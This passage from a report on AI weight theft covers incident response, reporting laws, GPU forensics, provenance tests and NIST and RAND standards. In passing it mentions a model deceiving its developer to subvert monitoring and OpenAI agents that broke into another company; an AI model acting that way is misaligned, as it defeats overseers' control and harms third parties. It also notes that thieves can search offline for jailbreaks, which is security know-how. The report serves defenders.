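5. Replace the credentials for logs and security tools, then those for the scheduler, storage and software deployment.
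6. Replace users' passwords and SSH keys once the login nodes are clean. In 2004, the Swedish centre NSC found that an intruder had stolen a brand-new password.

After the first three steps, it is usually better to prepare the remaining replacements and make them together, because an intruder who sees accounts disappearing one by one will hurry to use the rest. Nelson and colleagues recommend having a procedure ready for redeploying the main login system, which is hard to improvise during an attack.

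The training job uses a service account to save checkpoints. If responders revoke that account without warning, the job may keep running without saving anything until a hardware failure destroys hours of work. Responders can avoid this by giving the job a new credential right after a checkpoint and then revoking the old one.

Responders can't wait for any of this to finish before collecting evidence. They copy the evaluation node's memory and disks, the gateway's connection records and the storage logs to a system with its own administrators. They suspend the routine deletion of logs and old checkpoints, because on some file systems nobody can match a log entry to a file name after the file is gone. They also calculate a fingerprint of each copy and record who handled it, because a theft of frontier weights might reach a court. Nelson and colleagues observe that many incidents never do, and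 so don't need such a formal chain of custody.

The responders should also log their own actions. Otherwise, if one of them opens the checkpoint at 05:00 to confirm that it is intact, the storage log will contain another unexplained read.

The company hosting the outside storage account may hold the most useful evidence. Its records may show who opened the account and whether other files arrived earlier. If the company freezes the account before anyone downloads the 45 gigabytes, that may also keep the data from spreading further. The legal team should ask it on Sunday to freeze the account and preserve its records, since it may delete logs on a schedule.

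### The following weeks

The activity may still turn out to be innocent. For example, another engineer may have scheduled a test with the wrong file path, and the 45 gigabytes may have been results sent to a contractor's new storage account. In that case, the company has lost a night's evaluations and learned that its evaluation account can read files it doesn't need.

If nobody finds such an explanation, the team has to search more widely. Nelson and colleagues say that estimating the size of an incident is one of the hardest parts of the work. They advise looking for traces on other possible targets as well as the machines already known to be involved, because a superficial search can let an intruder continue elsewhere indefinitely. In this case, the team would look for other reads by the evaluation account, other uploads to the same destination and other logins from the same address, going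 back at least a year if the logs allow it. Establishing whether a complete copy of the weights left is a separate problem.

Compromised nodes then need rebuilding. If the intruder is highly sophisticated and some of their methods remain unknown, the organisation may even have to replace the hardware of every compromised system, according to the guidance. Replacing a rack of GPU servers costs millions of dollars, so it makes sense mainly when there is evidence of firmware tampering. Limits on outgoing data should stay tighter than usual throughout, because an intruder who took 45 gigabytes has a reason to return.

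### After a confirmed theft

A developer can't take back a stolen copy of its model, but it can reduce the damage. Governments need to know both that the model was stolen and what it can do. If internal tests found that it gives substantial help with biological weapons or finds serious software flaws, the agencies that deal with those threats can prepare. The developer can also use its own copy to find and report software flaws before the thief exploits them.

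Other laboratories need to know quickly how the intruder got in, because they may use the same suppliers. Nelson and colleagues note that the same attacks often affect several organisations at once, and that sharing detection methods makes attacks harder to carry out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Universities outside the informal circle of British centres fared worst in the European attacks of 2020, so a warning should also reach smaller developers and cloud providers.

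Cloud providers can help look for the model in use, since serving a large model to many users takes many accelerators. The developer can watch for unfamiliar services whose answers closely resemble its model's. Neither method is likely to find a thief who runs the model privately on their own hardware.

The theft also weakens safeguards on the copy the developer still controls. Someone with the weights can search offline, without limit or supervision, for prompts that get past the model's refusals, and then try them on the public service. The developer should retest the service assuming that attackers have the weights. It should also rely more on separate filters, and replace any that were stored with the weights. Any earlier safety assessment based on the weights being secret is out of date from the day of the theft.

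### Reporting duties

The laws aimed most directly at frontier developers mostly do not require them to report a theft of weights when it happens.

| Rule | When a weight theft counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | In force from 1 January 2027 |
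| EU, AI Act | If it leads to a "serious incident" | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU, code of practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Voluntary |

SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" only where this "results in death or bodily injury". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The amended RAISE Act, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words. Neither definition would cover the theft of a whole checkpoint if nobody had yet died or been injured as a result.

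Both laws also set a 24-hour deadline, but only for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under a literal reading, theft alone does not qualify as a critical safety incident when the stolen model is about to hurt someone but has not yet hurt anyone. A theft by the developer's own model might qualify on another ground, because the definition includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

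If injuries followed months later, the developer would have to connect them to the theft, which is hard when it doesn't know who has the copy. New York's standard is stricter. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), a "reasonable belief" is enough to require a report, so a company can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one.

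A developer may report a theft voluntarily. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, but a theft that causes no injuries is not a critical safety incident under the law, so the exemption may not cover the report. A company worried about publicity would want legal advice on this before it needs to file a report.

The EU's rules come closer to covering the theft itself. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Its definition of a serious incident lists harms such as deaths, property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure, but does not mention stolen weights. The code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including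 the exfiltration of weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. It also asks for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, though it is unclear when the theft of a copied model would count as resolved.

American rules may soon change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier model law that covers incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. On 18 November the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let it order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These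 are still proposals, and California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Removing the injury condition would do more about stolen weights than a shutdown power, because a shutdown order cannot reach a copy on a thief's own machines.

### What developers have published about their plans

Both state laws require large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The injury condition limits the second requirement too, so a response plan can meet it without covering a theft that has hurt nobody. Developers may also redact details to protect their cybersecurity. This is sensible because a thief would benefit from knowing who can block a route out of the network and how long it takes, but it means outsiders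 can't tell whether a plan is detailed or vague.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to having procedures for a security incident involving model weights, and to running exercises to make sure it was ready to use them. This is the right kind of preparation, but without the exercises' results, the commitment is weak evidence that the company is ready.

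OpenAI's account of July 2026 is better evidence because it describes a real response. Five and a half hours passed between the alert of 19 July and the first action to stop the tests. In that time, a thief with an unblocked outbound connection of 1 gigabit per second could have sent 2.5 terabytes. The company's 30-minute rule will prevent such delays only if staff follow it at night and at weekends.

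A company could test its response to a suspected theft without touching a real model. Nelson and colleagues recommend periodic exercises to check procedures and train new staff. In one such exercise, the company could place a worthless file the size of a real checkpoint among its checkpoints, have a trusted employee read it at 03:00 on a Sunday, and measure how long the analyst on duty takes to block outbound transfers. Publishing that time would give a thief little help, and outsiders would learn more from it than from most written plans.

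## Finding out whether weights were copied

By Monday morning, the company in the Sunday case knows that 45 gigabytes left before the analyst blocked the outbound connection. Its managers want to know whether someone has their model. Answering that requires separate evidence for each of four claims.

| Claim | Best evidence | The Sunday case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could reach the weights | Permissions, network routes and credentials at the time | Yes, the evaluation account had permission |
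| Someone read them | Storage logs, preferably with byte counts | Yes, all 14 terabytes |
| The data left | Gateway and flow records, missing disks | 45 gigabytes of unknown content |
| Someone outside holds a working copy | The files themselves, or a model that behaves like the original | Nothing so far |

Investigators need a record of the permissions in effect during the intrusion, because responders start changing them within minutes. Lustre's changelog can't confirm that someone read a whole checkpoint, and encrypted test results look the same as encrypted weights in flow records.

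To run the model, a thief needs enough of the weights, the keys if the files are encrypted, and software that matches the model's structure. The 45 gigabytes alone are far too little.

Sometimes a copy of the weights turns up before any other evidence of copying. If a model's weights appear on a public website, they must have left some system, even if the developer's logs contain no trace of the transfer. The copy alone doesn't show which system they came from.

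### When finding nothing means something

After an intrusion, organisations often announce that they have found "no evidence" that data left their systems. That can be true because investigators searched complete records and found nothing, or because nobody kept records. When records are missing, it is more honest to say there is no evidence "either way", as Davenport did at Bath.

Bayes' rule shows how much a fruitless search is worth. Let *p* be the probability of a theft before the search and *d* the probability that the search would find a theft if there had been one. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a theft becomes

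p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

Suppose *p* is 10%. If a search finds nothing, the probability of theft falls to 5.3% if the search would have found half of all thefts, and to 0.1% if it would have found 99%. If nobody logged reads or transfers, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 10%, however long the investigators search.

Complete records allow a stronger conclusion because they can provide evidence that no exfiltration occurred by a given route. Suppose a machine the intruder couldn't alter counted every byte that left the weight zone through the gateway over the past year. The total is 60 terabytes, and investigators match all but 200 gigabytes to approved releases and other known transfers. If the smallest useful copy is 500 gigabytes, no complete copy left through the gateway that year.

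The conclusion holds only if the records cover every network exit and go back to the earliest date the intruder could have entered. The error in the count must also be below 0.5%, because an error of 300 gigabytes in 60 terabytes would leave room for a copy. Investigators must also check the size and destination of each approved transfer, since a thief could hide a copy inside a release. Even then, the gateway records would not show a copy carried out on a disk or stolen from a cloud provider that holds its own.

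Hugging Face used network records in this way to rule out bulk copying from one of its databases. In the Sunday case, a company with only a week of searchable records could hardly tell whether the 45 gigabytes were the last part of a longer theft.

### How quickly the evidence disappears

Clusters destroy a lot of evidence in normal operation, and the most detailed evidence usually goes first.

| Evidence | What it may contain | What destroys it |
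|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Weights on a node that should not have them | The end of the job, a GPU reset or the next program |
| Short-lived containers | An intruder's files and program output | Removal of the container, sometimes seconds after the job ends |
| Main memory | Running programs, keys and open connections | A reboot or loss of power |
| A node's own disk | Tools, command histories and temporary copies | Reinstallation |
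| Storage and flow records | Reads, transfer sizes and destinations | The retention limit, often weeks or months |
| An outside host's logs | Who opened the receiving account | The host's own deletion schedule |

Some nodes load their operating system into memory each time they start and keep nothing on disk, so a reboot erases their files along with the contents of memory. By default, Kubernetes keeps its event records, which include when containers started and failed, for only an hour. These records are separate from the audit log and can easily expire before anyone on call reads the alert.

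Routine cleaning threatens evidence more than hardware faults do. Faults are frequent across a whole cluster, but at the rate Salpekar and colleagues reported for Meta, a given server has only about a 7% chance of an interruption in a month. The resets and reboots that Guo and colleagues recommend between jobs wipe whatever the last user left. Before each cleaning, a cluster could save a small record of the running programs, their fingerprints and the open connections. It could also skip the cleaning on any node with an unresolved alert.

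### Forensics on GPUs and supercomputers

Forensic work on GPU memory is sparse and mostly old. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) tried to recover images that programs had left there. This was difficult because GPU memory has no labels marking where an image begins or what shape it has. The paper also describes earlier experiments that found leftover data in several kinds of GPU memory, including one that used the mix of colours in that data to infer which websites a person had visited.

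Looking for stolen weights is easier in one respect, because the developer has the original. An investigator can search a copy of the GPU's memory for distinctive stretches of the checkpoint, though not by exact matching if the thief has rounded the numbers or split them differently among GPUs. A match would be evidence of copying only on a node that had no reason to hold the model, since a training node would have the weights in memory anyway.

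There also seems to be little research on forensics for supercomputers, and investigators mostly have to use tools built for other purposes. For example, SIREN's fuzzy hashes could help trace an intruder's program from node to node. NCSA's attack records help investigators work out what an intruder probably did next, but not recover lost data.

### Collecting evidence from a running cluster

Investigators rarely need to stop 10,000 nodes. The scheduler's records list the nodes that the suspect account used, and login and flow records show which other nodes those contacted. The scheduler can then "drain" each of these nodes, letting its current job finish but assigning it no new work. Draining is too slow if the evidence is in the memory of a job that is about to end.

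For those nodes, investigators can copy the memory while the machine runs. At 2 gigabytes per second, copying 2 terabytes takes 17 minutes. The memory changes during that time, so the copy may combine the beginning of one event with the end of another. Freezing a single program avoids this. Kubernetes can briefly pause a container, save its state and let it continue. An NVIDIA tool suspends a program and moves its GPU memory into main memory, where ordinary forensic software can read it. Both rely on software on the node, so an intruder with root may be able to interfere with them.

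A suspect node is harder to investigate when it is part of a large training job. If the cluster has spares, as Lablup's did, operators can save a checkpoint, replace the node and restart. The job loses minutes, and investigators can leave the suspect machine switched on for days. On the remaining nodes, a script can collect a short list of running programs and network connections while the job pauses to save a checkpoint. At 50 megabytes per node, the whole cluster would produce 500 gigabytes, which is manageable.

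### Comparing two sets of weights

When police seize a disk or a suspicious model appears online, investigators can compare the files' fingerprints with the developer's. Unaltered files will match, which shows that the weights were copied. Rounding the weights or fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data) changes the files, so investigators then have to test whether the two models derive from the same original weights.

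Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed such tests for cases where the investigator has both sets of weights. A model's layers contain thousands of hidden units, which calculate its intermediate results. Their order is arbitrary and depends on the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally leaves their order unchanged. The test pairs the most similar units of the two models and checks whether the two units in each pair occupy the same position. It does this for every layer and combines the results into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

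The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design and identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and four of its descendants, the p-values from the two main tests were too small for a computer's standard number format to represent. For four unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88. The match was just as clear for a descendant that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount.

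Someone can defeat this version of the test by rearranging the weights. Zhu and colleagues built a second version, which compares two sets of internal signals that such a rearrangement should change together. It has no guaranteed error rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as p-values would be. It still recognised a model after the researchers replaced any one of 32 components and retrained that component from scratch. They describe this simulated attacker as only "strong-ish", and a state that could spend months on the attack might do better.

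A match doesn't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. Two companies' models will match without any theft if both were built from the same open model. The tests also classify a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, as independent, since its training starts from its own random weights. This helps investigators, because a match points to copied weights rather than copied answers.

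### Testing a model through its API

A thief who sells access to a stolen model doesn't hand over the weights, so investigators can only send it questions. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that such tests perform much worse than tests with access to the weights.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for inherited mistakes. The method selects 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. It asks the suspect model the same questions, with the answer options in different orders, and counts the matching choices. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the original matched it on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10.

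Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1%. Four earlier methods found 7% to 19%. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When the researchers used the same plain format for both models, the best earlier method found 82% and theirs found 90%. Changes such as new system instructions or a search tool had little effect on their method, which found 93.5% of related pairs in a separate test.

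The 1% false-match rate is based on 672 unrelated pairs, so the threshold depends on only six or seven errors. That rate is also too high for searching the internet. If a developer tested 1,000 services and one of them used its stolen model, the developer could expect about ten false matches and an 88% chance of finding the real one. All the models tested had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a provider who recognises the questions and changes the answers. They warn against using a match as the sole basis for an accusation.

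*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives stronger statistical evidence, if the developer has recorded the order of its training data. Models predict text seen late in training slightly better than text seen early. Developers normally shuffle the data, so an unrelated model should not show this pattern on the developer's training data. A correlation between the training order and how well the suspect model predicts each text is therefore evidence that the suspect was derived from the developer's model, and the test gives an exact p-value.

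In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had also made much worse at predicting ordinary text. Long further training also weakens the signal. After training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, one model needed 256 million tokens of queries to reach a p-value below 1 in 10,000, enough that a service's operator might well notice. Most models in its family were tested with 5 million.

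The developer must have kept the exact order of its training data, and a court may want to see it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. They also tried to identify a model from text alone. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens, while another worked with a few hundred but required retraining parts of the original model and lost its power after moderate fine-tuning.

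API tests can't easily distinguish theft from distillation, because a model trained on another's answers may pick up some of its mistakes and isn't strictly independent of the original's training run. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A close match with one of those companies' models could result from either theft or distillation.

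A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release, for example by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. A different fingerprint in each delivered copy could identify the recipient who leaked it. The fingerprint must be planted before the theft, and further training may remove it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches instead for prompts that already draw distinctive word choices from a model, so nothing has to be planted. This method beat earlier ones in the paper's own tests on about 700 suspect models, but did little better than chance in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, where the prompt formats often differed.

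### Three leaks

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images. The company's source code and image models soon circulated on file-sharing networks. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan.

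Outsiders were running the models, so no statistical test was needed to establish that they had working copies. NovelAI's logs could help explain how the data had left. Meta's logs could at best narrow the list of suspects, because approved researchers were allowed to download the files and the unauthorised copying happened on someone else's machine.

The third case left room for doubt. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and its answers resembled those of the French developer Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a watermarked copy, with rounded weights, of an older model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues' test later found the link to Llama 2, and found no such link for two other models of the same size and design. That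 result alone would have pointed investigators to Meta's open model, and they would have needed Mensch's statement to trace miqu to Mistral.

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. This is only modest reassurance, because developers often have no legal duty to report a theft, and all three leaks became known only because someone published the files, which a thief who wanted an advantage over competitors would not do.

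### The Ding case

The best public account of how a company discovered that an insider working on AI had copied files involves documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. His job gave him permission to read them. Google monitored and logged certain transfers, but he had first converted the files to another format, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

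Google did detect a further upload, to another personal account, on 2 December 2023. Six days later, Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December.

Google reopened the matter on 29 December after learning that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. According to the indictment, Google discovered the earlier uploads only then, when it searched his past network activity. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. In January 2024 the FBI obtained a warrant for Ding's cloud accounts and found the files.

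The first upload was then 19 months old. If Google had kept network records for only a year, investigators would have missed the first seven months of copying. The early December alert was correct and a person followed it up, but the inquiry seems to have stopped at the upload that triggered it. When an employee with access to model weights is confirmed to have made an unauthorised transfer, investigators should search everything that person has sent out, as far back as the logs go. A signed promise to delete the files is no substitute, because nobody can check it without searching the person's devices and accounts.

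The evidence that Ding copied files was stronger in court than the evidence of why he did it. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors showed that he took more than 2,000 pages and downloaded them to his own computer shortly before resigning, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

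The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

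## How mature the standards, products and tests are

In a mature field, operators would agree on what defenders must do, and tools would run on thousands of nodes without slowing them much. Staff would be trained to use those tools, and tests would show that the defences catch intruders. Security for office networks has made much progress towards this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used security standards and judged them effective in the environments they were written for. Its main finding was that they were not designed for AI training.

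### Three NIST publications

The most specific official guidance for large clusters comes from three NIST publications. The first, SP 800-223, published in 2024, divides a supercomputer into four zones. Guo and colleagues describe it as "a conceptual guide, not a checklist of requirements". It recommends measures such as separate physical networks, but an auditor could not use it to pass or fail a cluster.

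The second, SP 800-234, is closer to a checklist. It is an overlay, which adapts an existing list of security controls to one kind of system. NIST published the final version, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), on 4 May, a year after a draft with the same title (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025). The draft took the 287 controls that NIST recommends for systems of moderate sensitivity, added one that limits simultaneous sessions, and adapted 60 of the 288 to supercomputers. The final version also adapts 60.

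The third, SP 800-239, is the July 2026 draft on AI data centers. It analyses threats and suggests solutions, but leaves detailed guidelines for later. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centers lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices specific to them. The public comment period closed on 25 September, and by early December NIST did not appear to have published the comments or a final version. A developer who wanted to follow an official NIST standard in December 2026 would therefore have to use the one for supercomputers.

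That standard may be too weak for frontier weights. The US government uses the moderate baseline for systems whose compromise would cause "serious" harm, and a stricter one where the harm could be "severe or catastrophic". The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the stricter baseline. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) also wrote the overlay with other systems in mind. They work for government agencies, national laboratories, universities and a public supercomputing centre, and none is listed under an AI developer or a large cloud provider.

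### Logging, monitoring and incident response in the overlay

The draft overlay allows operators to log less when logging would slow the system, as long as the added risk is tolerable. It suggests looking for duplicate records first, since a parallel job can record the same event on many nodes. It also warns that cutting records of administrators' actions may be riskier than cutting other records.

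When operators cannot log everything, the draft gives the management zone the highest priority, followed by the access zone, with storage and compute nodes last. This order suits an operator who mainly fears that an intruder will take over the whole system. It works less well against weight theft, because storage logs show which account read a checkpoint, and an operator who followed the order could end up with almost no records of file reads despite excellent records of administrators' commands. The draft does tell operators to match logging to their own risks, so a developer with secret weights could justify moving storage to the top.

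The draft recommends collecting logs centrally and responding quickly if collection fails. A quick response matters most for nodes without disks, which have nowhere to store their logs during an outage. Operators may set different retention periods for different logs, but the draft does not suggest any lengths.

The draft says that traffic to and from a supercomputer can overwhelm ordinary corporate network monitoring tools. It suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic, as Berkeley Lab did, so that the original isn't slowed. A sensor that receives only a copy can raise an alarm, but another device has to stop the transfer.

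Incident response is the weakest part. The draft leaves all 13 incident response controls unchanged, although Guo and colleagues had warned in 2024 that such controls may be hard to apply to very large file systems and that copying a whole system for forensics may be infeasible. NIST's general incident guidance doesn't fill the gap, because its 2025 edition dropped most of the step-by-step instructions. Operators have to work out for themselves how to isolate a node without stopping a training run.

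### Where the overlay relaxes ordinary rules

Much of the draft overlay consists of exceptions made for speed or for long-running jobs. Most are reasonable, but several make an intruder harder to detect.

| Ordinary rule | What the draft overlay accepts | Consequence for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Users must log in again after a set time | Outside the management zone, often never; a screen lock can compensate | A stolen session may remain usable for a long time |
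| Logins need a second factor | Required on entry and for a change of identity, but not for moves between nodes | An intruder who keeps one stolen identity meets no further check |
| Only approved programs may run | Users may write and install their own | An unfamiliar program is weak evidence of an attack |
| Malware scanners check stored files | Regular scans of large file systems may be infeasible | Hostile files may sit in storage until someone runs them |
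| Scanners check every machine for known flaws | One of a group of identical nodes may be enough | The scan misses a node that someone has altered |
| Encryption protects internal traffic | Private networks can take its place | An intruder on the private network may be able to read the traffic |

The exception for second factors matters most when a researcher's account is stolen. An attacker who has taken over a session can move between nodes under the same username, which the Hopper detector would not flag either. The defender then depends on records of what the account does, especially the storage logs, which the draft lists near the bottom.

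### Monitoring in RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) defines five security levels by type of attacker instead of type of computer. The first should stop amateurs, the second opportunistic professionals, and the third criminal organisations and insiders. The fourth is for ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth is for the few operations those states make a top priority. Each level builds on those below.

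At the fourth level, the developer continuously checks every device with access to the weights for signs of compromise. It also tries to steal its own weights, both by hand and with automated tools, and employs security staff with experience of state attackers. It must meet the US government's high standard for cloud services, which is stricter than the overlay's baseline. The attempted thefts test the whole chain from log to response, which is much more demanding than keeping logs.

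The fifth level adds supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections and an active search for unknown software flaws. Most of its other additions make the weights harder to copy. The weights stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model, and strict transfer rules should keep even authorised staff from taking out large amounts of data. The list sets no time limit for detecting a theft, so two developers could both claim to meet the level with very different detection times.

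The experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed on the first two security levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the third level's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others expected to be ineffective and very disruptive. Almost all agreed that a security team first needs modern infrastructure that lets it monitor and control its systems.

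RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach security level 5 (SL5). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) began turning that level into a standard with ten families of controls. The standard is at version 0.1 and notes gaps where governments may eventually have to help.

### Which tools have evidence behind them

Several monitoring tools run on GPU clusters or supercomputers, but the people who sell, wrote or operate them have done most of the measuring.

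| Tool | Known use or test | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's Falcon agent | CoreWeave's GPU cloud | The vendor, which advertises no effect on speed |
| Tetragon | Ten servers, four of them with GPUs | Cisco, which owns the company that created it |
| DenyRoot | Tests on up to eight GPU nodes | The Swiss centre that wrote it |
| Zeek | 100-gigabit research networks | The sites that use it |
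| Attack prediction model | Live traffic at NCSA | Its developers, partly with real past attacks |
| Memory inspection from a DPU | Vendors' products | Vendors; the closest independent test dates from 2004 |

Research centres have less reason than vendors to exaggerate, but they still measured their own work. Houssel and colleagues independently compared the underlying Linux methods on a single server. No outside group appears to have published a test of any of these tools on thousands of synchronized nodes.

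In 2024, Guo and colleagues wrote that the security tools suitable for HPC are inadequate. Many products are designed for stand-alone computers, and some stop working when a node keeps its files on remote storage. Vendors often don't know how supercomputers operate, so centres write their own tools. These may introduce new flaws, and some organisations refuse to accept them.

Secure configuration has advanced further than detection. In 2022, three US national laboratories and a defence agency published a security checklist for TOSS 4, an operating system for their clusters. Software can automatically check a machine against such a list. For example, it can verify that logging is on, but not that anyone would recognise a theft in the logs.

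Skilled staff are also in short supply. The guide attributes some of these shortages to the small number of HPC suppliers. The draft overlay calls for role-specific training for users and administrators, but doesn't define what it should cover or how to test it.

### How tests of detection can mislead

In a red-team exercise, testers try to reach an agreed target, such as a dummy checkpoint, while the defenders work as usual. Both sides then compare notes to see which steps raised alerts and whether anyone acted on them, so this is the most realistic of the common tests.

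A few successes prove little, however. If a SOC detects each attack independently with probability *r*, it will catch all of *n* attacks with probability *r*ⁿ. The lowest detection rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is

r = 0.05^(1/n).

After one success, the true detection rate could be as low as 5%. After ten, it could be as low as 74%, and a team would need 59 successes in a row to support a claim of 95%. Automation makes that many attempts practical, but running the same script 59 times shows only that the SOC can catch that script. Exercises can also overstate the defenders' ability if the defenders know the date, or if the attackers have two weeks for a job on which an intelligence service would spend a year. Managers may also exclude the training run from testing because a mistake would be expensive.

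Teams often measure their coverage with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that intruders have used. A SOC with detection rules for 90 of 100 relevant techniques may report 90% coverage. The gaps are usually not random, because rules are hardest to write for actions that resemble normal work, such as logging in with a valid account or reading a shared file. A thief may need little else, and so could avoid every rule. If the gaps were random, a thief who used four techniques would meet at least one rule more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that has never fired in a test also counts the same towards the percentage as one that works every week.

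Teams measure time to detect from the start of hostile activity, but they choose different end points. In OpenAI's June incident, the first alert came after about a day, and the company took the server offline eight days later. A company could accurately publish only the time to first alert and look much better prepared.

Dwell time leaves out undiscovered intrusions, so better detection can raise the reported average. Suppose a company finds nine intrusions after one day each and misses a tenth, so it reports an average of one day. If better tools reveal the tenth after 300 days, the average rises to about 31 days, even though detection has improved. The median would still be one day and wouldn't reflect the 300-day intrusion.

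For model weights, it is more useful to compare the time needed to block an unapproved transfer with the time needed to copy the model. Copying can take only hours, so even an average blocking time of one day would be far too slow.

### Published exercises on clusters

NCSA has published the most informative tests. Its model succeeded against all ten inserted attacks, but the people who built the model also chose the attacks. By the formula above, ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 74%. Wilson's 2021 test of monitoring scripts did not measure whether an analyst would have noticed the simulated attacks in the logs.

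The Los Alamos exercise is weaker evidence for clusters, and a detector can score well on it by learning that one red team's habits.

No AI developer appears to have published an exercise in which a team tried to copy weights out of a training cluster. Full-scale tests are difficult because, according to the draft overlay, few operators can afford a test system as large as the real one. A realistic exercise therefore usually has to run on the production cluster.

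### Are private tools far ahead?

Published research may be a poor guide to what the largest companies use. Cloud operators employ large security teams, design some of their own chips and network equipment, and have years of experience isolating customers who share hardware. They also have good security reasons not to disclose their defenses. Anthropic's prototype for checking inference outputs already runs on its production service, at a much larger scale than most academic tests.

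However, people who knew some of these private systems have been cautious. RAND interviewed eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and still judged the highest level to be out of reach. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it could not yet stop the most capable attackers. The events at OpenAI and Hugging Face also showed that working sensors are of limited use when people misjudge alerts or never receive them. Private tools are probably well ahead of published ones, but there is little reason to think they have solved the problem.

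AI laboratories haven't disclosed enough to settle how mature their defenses are. Anthropic has described its limits on outgoing data without giving the numbers. OpenAI published exact response times for July 2026, but only after its agents had broken into another company. Neither appears to have published a detection rate or the result of a timed drill. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that companies either treat AI clusters like ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls, with no proven basis for comparing them. It found that the industry also lacks common terms for events such as the theft of model weights, so two companies' incident counts might not measure the same thing.

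### Outside auditors under the White House accord

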